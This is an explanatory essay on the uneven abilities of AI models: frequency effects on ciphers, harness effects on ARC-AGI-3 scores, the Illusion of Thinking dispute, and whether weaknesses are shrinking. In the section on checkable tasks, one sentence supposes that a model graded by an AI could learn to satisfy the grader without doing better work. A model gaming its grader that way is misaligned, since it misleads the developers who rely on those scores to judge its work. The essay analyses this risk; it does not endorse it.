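Random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of being solved, so the chance that a million random boards include none of these is

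(1 − 1/3,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 72%

The model must have been able to make the last move, because every puzzle it solved reached a board one move from the end. Yet it failed when a puzzle started from such a board. A person would recognise the position in either place, but the model had learned what usually follows a long series of moves.

### How common the task and the answer are

Language models learn from text in which some tasks and phrases are much more common than others. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that these frequencies affect models' performance even on tasks where only a fixed rule should matter, because models are trained mainly to predict the next word of internet text. The researchers expected models to do better when the task is common, when the right answer is likely text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is too.

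One test used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12, though both follow the same rule. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when it was 12.

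GPT-4 was also more accurate when the correct answer was a likely sentence. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were likely sentences and 13% when they were unlikely ones. Its accuracy at reversing a list of words was 97% when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it wasn't.

Suppose the coded letters make the right sentence 20 times as plausible as a wrong one, but the wrong one is 100 times as common in ordinary text. A system that combines both kinds of evidence will favour the wrong sentence by 100 to 20, or 5 to 1. If the right sentence is the more common one, giving weight to how common a sentence is helps to correct mistakes.

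People would probably also do worse on unlikely sentences, because they couldn't use the meaning to catch mistakes. But someone working through the alphabet letter by letter would find a shift of 12 about as easy as a shift of 13. The difference in performance between common and rare tasks is therefore better evidence of a tendency that people don't share.

Training for reasoning reduced the effect but didn't remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. The model did about equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks, but it did better on the common version when the examples were harder. For instance, when the words to be sorted all began with the letter "i", it was better at putting them in alphabetical order than in reverse alphabetical order. Its accuracy also still depended heavily on how likely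 the answer was, ranging on ciphers from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

The model also used more test-time reasoning on some rare tasks. For example, it almost always made correct acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, but it used far more reasoning for the second letters. Equal accuracy can therefore hide a difference in difficulty, which may lower accuracy on the rarer task when a model has less time or a harder problem.

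More recent evidence also supports this explanation, but less directly. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a prompting method that helped more with uncommon cipher shifts than with common ones, possibly because the prompts explained how to go from the end of the alphabet back to the beginning. Some of the weakness on rare shifts could therefore be avoided without new training. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small models random letters, for which all shifts are equally likely, and the models still favoured some shifts. This supports the idea that models start with biases towards some shifts, but it is not evidence that those biases come from how common each shift is online.

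*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested newer models on famous probability puzzles and on disguised versions with the same structure. The models were nearly perfect on most of the originals, but their accuracy was more than 20% lower on average on the disguised versions. Models that didn't reason step by step did worst. Several models also gave "switch", the classic answer to one of the famous puzzles, to a similar puzzle that needed a different answer. The models may have memorised the famous puzzles, which is a more specific explanation than a general preference for common text. The disguised versions may also be harder for people.

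### What a computer can check

After learning from text, many models go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt a problem many times and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A computer can run tests to see which attempts at a programming problem worked, but it can't check in the same way whether a condolence letter is tactful.

Karpathy argues that models improve fastest at tasks with checkable results. In The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, he contrasts OpenAI's paid coding model, which can spend an hour restructuring a large program, with the free voice mode, which answers simple questions badly. But he describes the voice mode as outdated, and the coding model has a much better harness, so the contrast is weak evidence that checkable results made the difference.

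A more informative test would be whether training on checkable tasks also improves a model's work on other tasks. There are some signs that it does. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini lost the least accuracy on the altered medical exam, and o1-preview was much better than earlier models at rare kinds of word puzzles. But a computer can check the answers to these tasks too, so the results are weak evidence of transfer to tasks whose answers it can't check.

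The evidence against transfer is mostly anecdotal, such as thezvi's complaint that GPT-6.2 Astra misjudges what its user wants. If developers use an AI grader for tasks with no automatic check, a model could learn to satisfy the grader without doing better work. The Decoder mentions 2025 rumours that OpenAI had a "universal verifier" for training models in every field, but nothing concrete had appeared by the time of the article.

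A stronger test would give only one of two copies of the same model extra training in mathematics and programming. Judges who didn't know which copy was which would then compare the advice, letters and plans each copy produced. These comparisons would also help measure progress in writing, which may look slow partly because it is harder to measure than progress in mathematics.

Karpathy's argument explains some strengths better than it explains weaknesses. Tasks are easier to train for when their answers can be checked, but developers haven't necessarily trained models on all of them. For example, a computer can draw a clock showing any time and check whether a model reads it correctly, yet even the top model on ClockBench did far worse than people. Developers may not have trained it much on clocks.

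### Matching causes to failures

The evidence for a cause is strongest when researchers have changed it and measured the effect. They have not run this kind of test for many of the failures in deployed systems and frontier models.

| Failure | Likely cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray network does worse at a new hospital | Shortcut | Strong, because changing the cue changed the results |
| GPT-4 fails on rare ciphers | Rarity in training text | Strong, because the rule was the same for common and rare shifts |
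| Models read clocks as 10:10 | Shortcut | Moderate, because the error matches a habit in advertising photographs |
| KataGo loses to encirclement | Gaps in the games it played against itself | Moderate, because more examples stopped known attacks but not new variations |
| Co-folding models leave a drug in a blocked pocket | Few examples of drugs that don't fit | Plausible, because researchers mostly publish successful fits |
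| Claudius gives away discounts | Training to be helpful | Weak, because it rests on Anthropic's suspicion |

Models could fail the car-wash question for more than one reason. They seem to use distance as a shortcut, since a short distance is usually a good reason to walk. But models can also state that the car has to be at the car wash and still recommend walking, much as Tsiokos's networks could calculate a total without using it in their predictions. This is only an analogy, because nobody has traced that fact through a frontier model as he traced the totals through his small networks.

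The error on the kiwi problem also has more than one possible cause. A model may have learned a shortcut from school exercises, which is to use every number in the calculation. It may also have read a remark about size as an instruction to subtract, because similar wording often means that. An experiment could separate these explanations by training small models on exercises with different shares of irrelevant numbers.

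Some failures don't fit any of these causes well. Tiny pixel changes can make a classifier mislabel familiar kinds of pictures, and they still worked on classifiers that developers had trained to resist them. Frontier models miscount mugs, even though mugs are ordinary objects and the answer is easy to check. Calling this poor vision describes the failure but doesn't explain it. According to The Yale Review, OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever suspects a more fundamental weakness in how models generalise.

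Other failures come from the system around a model. Waymo's cars stalled during the San Francisco power cut because too many of them requested human help at once, and better training data alone might not have prevented that. Claudius's blue-blazer episode remains unexplained.

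## Is the unevenness shrinking as models improve?

Researchers disagree about whether AI models will remain uneven. If a failure comes from a gap in the training data, developers can fix it by adding the missing data, but if it comes from the way neural networks generalise, fixing it this way will do little to prevent other failures.

### Why the failures might last

Melanie Mitchell, the computer scientist who wrote the Yale Review essay, argues that language models' inconsistency probably comes from limits built into them. They learn by predicting the next word, whereas people explore, act on the world to see what happens, and care about the consequences. Mitchell takes the models' bizarre errors as evidence that any internal picture they have of the world is unlike ours. If so, a model could improve at many tasks and still fail where no person would.

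Ilya Sutskever has argued that predicting text well requires an understanding of the world, and that models have begun to acquire one. But he says that they "generalize dramatically worse than people", according to The Yale Review. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. He would expect a student who did well after 100 hours to have the better career, because that student learned more from each example. A model gets even more practice than the first student, so its programming scores are weak evidence of how it will handle unfamiliar work.

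Vinay Chaudhri, who studies how computers can represent knowledge, argues that models need explicit knowledge, meaning facts and rules that people can inspect and programs can check. Nobody can look up what a language model has learned about car washes, or correct it in one place. A written rule, such as a checkout's ban on prices below cost, also applies every time. His proposal would help less with the car-wash question, because the models usually knew the missing fact but didn't use it.

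### Why they might be temporary

The best opposing argument is that models have often overcome weaknesses that were supposed to last. François Chollet, a cofounder of the non-profit ARC Prize, designed the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 to test reasoning that a model couldn't simply memorise. Models took four years to go from 0% to 5% on these puzzles, he wrote in a statement quoted by Willison (2024). OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%. By November 2026, the best models had reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on its harder successor, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

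Guanghan Ning, who runs a private test of puzzle games, expects reasoning in games to improve as programming did. Developers first focus on a prominent test, researchers add more unusual cases, and models gradually learn a wider range of tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports his comparison with programming tests, which went from short exercises to regularly updated competitions and then to the work of coding agents. Because publicity attracts training effort, this gives a reason to expect that published weaknesses will disappear, but a weaker reason to expect the same of weaknesses that nobody has noticed.

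### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) tests models on games that are new to them and that people can solve. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a set of legal actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. People with no instructions solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

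The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with a person:

score for a level = (human actions / model actions)², up to a maximum of 100%

On ARC-AGI-3, if a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model scores 1%. At launch, the human baseline came from the second-best of ten first-time players, so matching it was harder than matching an average player. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. A player who finished every level but needed 44% more actions than the baseline would get about that score. A model can therefore score low because it played inefficiently or because it failed to finish.

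The best model scored about 0.5% on ARC Prize's unpublished games in March 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Astra also scored 99.9% on the same games with a different harness.

### What the second harness changed

OpenAI had complained about the original harness in July. It found that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the record became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the model's score on the published games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

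For Astra, ARC Prize used two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations, using features that the model's developer provides. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
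|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but the second harness added 36 points even at the maximum setting. With that harness, the choice of setting made almost no difference to the score. When reasoning was set to "none", there was presumably little reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain at that setting probably came from a better record of earlier play.

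With the Provider Adapter at the maximum setting, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline in this comparison was the median among players who completed the level. The result doesn't extend to the Standard harness, where Astra scored much lower. Action counts also don't measure cost. The full run cost $17,332, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

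In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) credits the near-perfect score to a harness she describes as OpenAI's. But the Provider Adapter handles memory and doesn't explain the games. Chollet makes a similar distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, where he accepts general settings that any customer can use and rejects harnesses built for the test. He acknowledges that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue".

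An experiment with Duke University shows why he rejects custom harnesses. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder. The harness's builders had evidently supplied much of the skill. Astra had no such help with the rules, and people also remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so I think 99.9% is the better measure of whether it can learn these games. The Standard harness is still better for comparing models from different companies, because it gives them all the same interface.

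### Had the models learned to learn?

Models from several companies now score at or near 100% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all from November 2026. The list doesn't name the harness, but its score for GPT-6 is the one from the Provider Adapter, so the new results are not comparable with 62.7%.

These scores refute the claim that language models can't work out unfamiliar rules. They are weaker evidence against Sutskever's view, because the action count covers only a model's experience within a game, and the model may have practised on thousands of similar games beforehand. The format of ARC-AGI-3 became public in March, so developers had time to train for it even without access to the unpublished games.

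July results from Ning's private test, Witness, showed a much smaller improvement from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 than ARC-AGI-3 had. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on similar games, though he couldn't tell what data Anthropic had used.

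Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad game could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite scoring much lower overall. The Decoder reports that Ning later agreed that the new model had made broader but smaller gains on Witness. The exchange came before Astra's release, so it does not show whether the later models' skill carries over more widely.

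The results partly support Chaudhri. Astra wrote down the rules and positions in its own compact notation, and ARC Prize thought its notes unusually precise. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, went further and made models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happened, and plan with it. They reported about 99% on the published games using Claude Opus 4.8, with the lower-scoring games rerun on Claude Fable 5, and didn't change either model's internal settings. Nobody else has verified that score. Explicit rules seem to help, but here the models wrote the rules themselves instead of needing people to supply them.

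ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence. It points out that the games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format. The player also sees what each action does, usually at once, while someone who gives a customer bad advice may never learn that it was bad.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

A dispute over older puzzles shows how hard it can be to tell a weakness in a model from a fault in its test. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles that they could make steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes

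2ⁿ − 1 moves

or 31 moves for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

Reasoning helped the models with puzzles of medium difficulty, but their accuracy collapsed to zero on puzzles beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models reasoned less, although they hadn't reached their output limit. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't prevent the collapse.

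Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which lists Claude Opus as a co-author. He argued that the models had run out of space to write down all the moves, and that they did well when they could write a program to generate them instead. He later said the reply had begun as a joke and contained errors, but its objections still deserve an answer.

The limit on output can explain failures only on the largest puzzles. Suppose a model can write 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and each move takes ten. A solution for 12 disks would fit, at about 41,000 tokens, but one for 13 would need about 82,000. Eight disks need only about 2,600, yet when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiment in smaller steps in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), they found that models still had trouble at around eight disks. The programming result is also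 weak evidence of reasoning, because the program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise.

Lawsen's other objection was correct. In a puzzle about getting pairs of people across a river, the Apple researchers had used a three-person boat with six or more pairs, which makes the puzzle impossible, and had counted the models' failure to solve it as an error. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that models could solve versions with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. Those versions are easier than their size suggests, because that many pairs need a boat for at least four people, and a boat that size can repeatedly take two pairs across and bring one back.

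Some of the river-crossing failures were on solvable puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves, though it almost always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that river-crossing puzzles of this size are rare online, which would make this the same kind of failure as GPT-4's trouble with rare ciphers.

The finding that survives is that reasoning models from early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a long, exact procedure, even when they had room to write it down. This doesn't make their reasoning an illusion. With a 0.5% chance of a slip on each move, and no corrections, the chance of a perfect solution would be

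0.995³¹ ≈ 86%, 0.995²⁵⁵ ≈ 28% and 0.995¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.6%

The score would collapse even though the solver was just as good at each move as before. People would probably slip too if they had to write out 255 moves, but the Apple researchers didn't test any people. The experiment also can't show whether the models of late 2026 have the same weakness.

### Do abilities rise together?

If a model's abilities all improved together, developers could expect general progress to raise the weak ones too. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found some evidence that abilities do rise together in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). He looked statistically for a few factors underlying models' scores on many tests. One general factor explained much of the variation between models, so a model that did well on one test tended to do well on others.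 There was also a smaller second factor, which he called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's models scored high on it. Models with high scores on this factor tended to be strong at agent tasks and relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

A strong general factor doesn't mean that abilities are becoming more equal. Suppose four generations of a model score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% in mathematics, and 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% at counting objects. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so a single factor explains all the variation, but the gap between them grows from 15 points to 60.

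The factor may also reflect little more than the passage of time. Newer models usually have more computing power and better training than older ones, so they do better on most tests. A comparison of models from the same period can look quite different. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, came out less than six weeks apart in autumn 2026. ARC Prize lists these scores:

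| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

The models' scores differed more on the third test than the first two columns would suggest. A difference in harness could explain some of the gap, and the squared scoring formula exaggerates it. Even so, scores on two abstract reasoning tests were a poor guide to scores on the same organisation's next one.

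An average also can't reveal a weakness that none of its tests cover. If the tests are mostly academic questions and programming problems, the general factor won't show whether models are getting better at reading clocks or working out what a user meant.

### Do particular failures get fixed?

Published failures often get fixed, and recently the fixes have come faster. Models took four years to reach 5% on ARC-AGI-1 but about six months to go from 0.5% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3. The strongest models also no longer overlook that the car is needed in questions like the one about the car wash.

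But a fix can be much narrower than the problem. KataGo learned to beat one encircling attack and lost to the next, and Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after a software update. A failure can also return. thezvi writes of GPT-6.2 Astra's trouble working out what its user wants, "We thought those days were behind us". To find out whether developers have fixed a weakness or only the published example, testers need to use examples the developers haven't seen and repeat the test on later versions.

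### Are new failures as easy to find?

A model can pass every published failure case and still be as brittle as before if testers can find new failures just as easily. The relevant measure is how much work it takes to find one. If 100 new everyday questions produced 20 failures last year and two this year, testers now have to write ten times as many questions for each failure they find. A collection of 136 hard cases can't show this on its own, because testers could have found them in 500 attempts or 50,000.

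I know of no count of the failures testers can find in successive frontier models. The closest evidence comes from Go, where nine rounds of defence made it harder to build an attack from scratch but didn't prevent it. The evidence for language models is indirect. The best ones do well on single attempts at *Humanity's Last Exam*, although its questions had defeated earlier models. This suggests that questions older models failed are now a poor way to find failures in newer ones, but it doesn't show how quickly a determined tester could find others.

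The exam's developers could supply the missing figure by applying their filter to a new batch of questions each year, using that year's models, and reporting the share that passed it. The question writers would have to put in about the same effort each year and not learn from the models' answers, or the figures would partly reflect changes in the writers' skill.

### Is the gap between the best and worst abilities narrowing?

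The gap between a model's strong and weak abilities can widen even as the weak ones improve, if the strong ones improve faster. There is some reason to expect this, because developers can most easily train models on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and models are already very good at many of those.

The few measurements don't settle whether the unevenness is shrinking. Gemini's jaggedness index fell from one version to the next, but a test ceiling may explain much of the fall. Whether GPT-5's ability profile is more even than GPT-4's depends on whether the comparison includes memory storage.

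Properly measuring whether the unevenness is shrinking would require testing several generations of models on the same broad set of tasks, including some that no developer has specifically trained for. Each task would need a human baseline and room to score well above it. Near-perfect scores make this harder because a test can't measure improvement beyond 100%, so it can't show whether a model's strongest abilities are still improving faster than its weakest ones.
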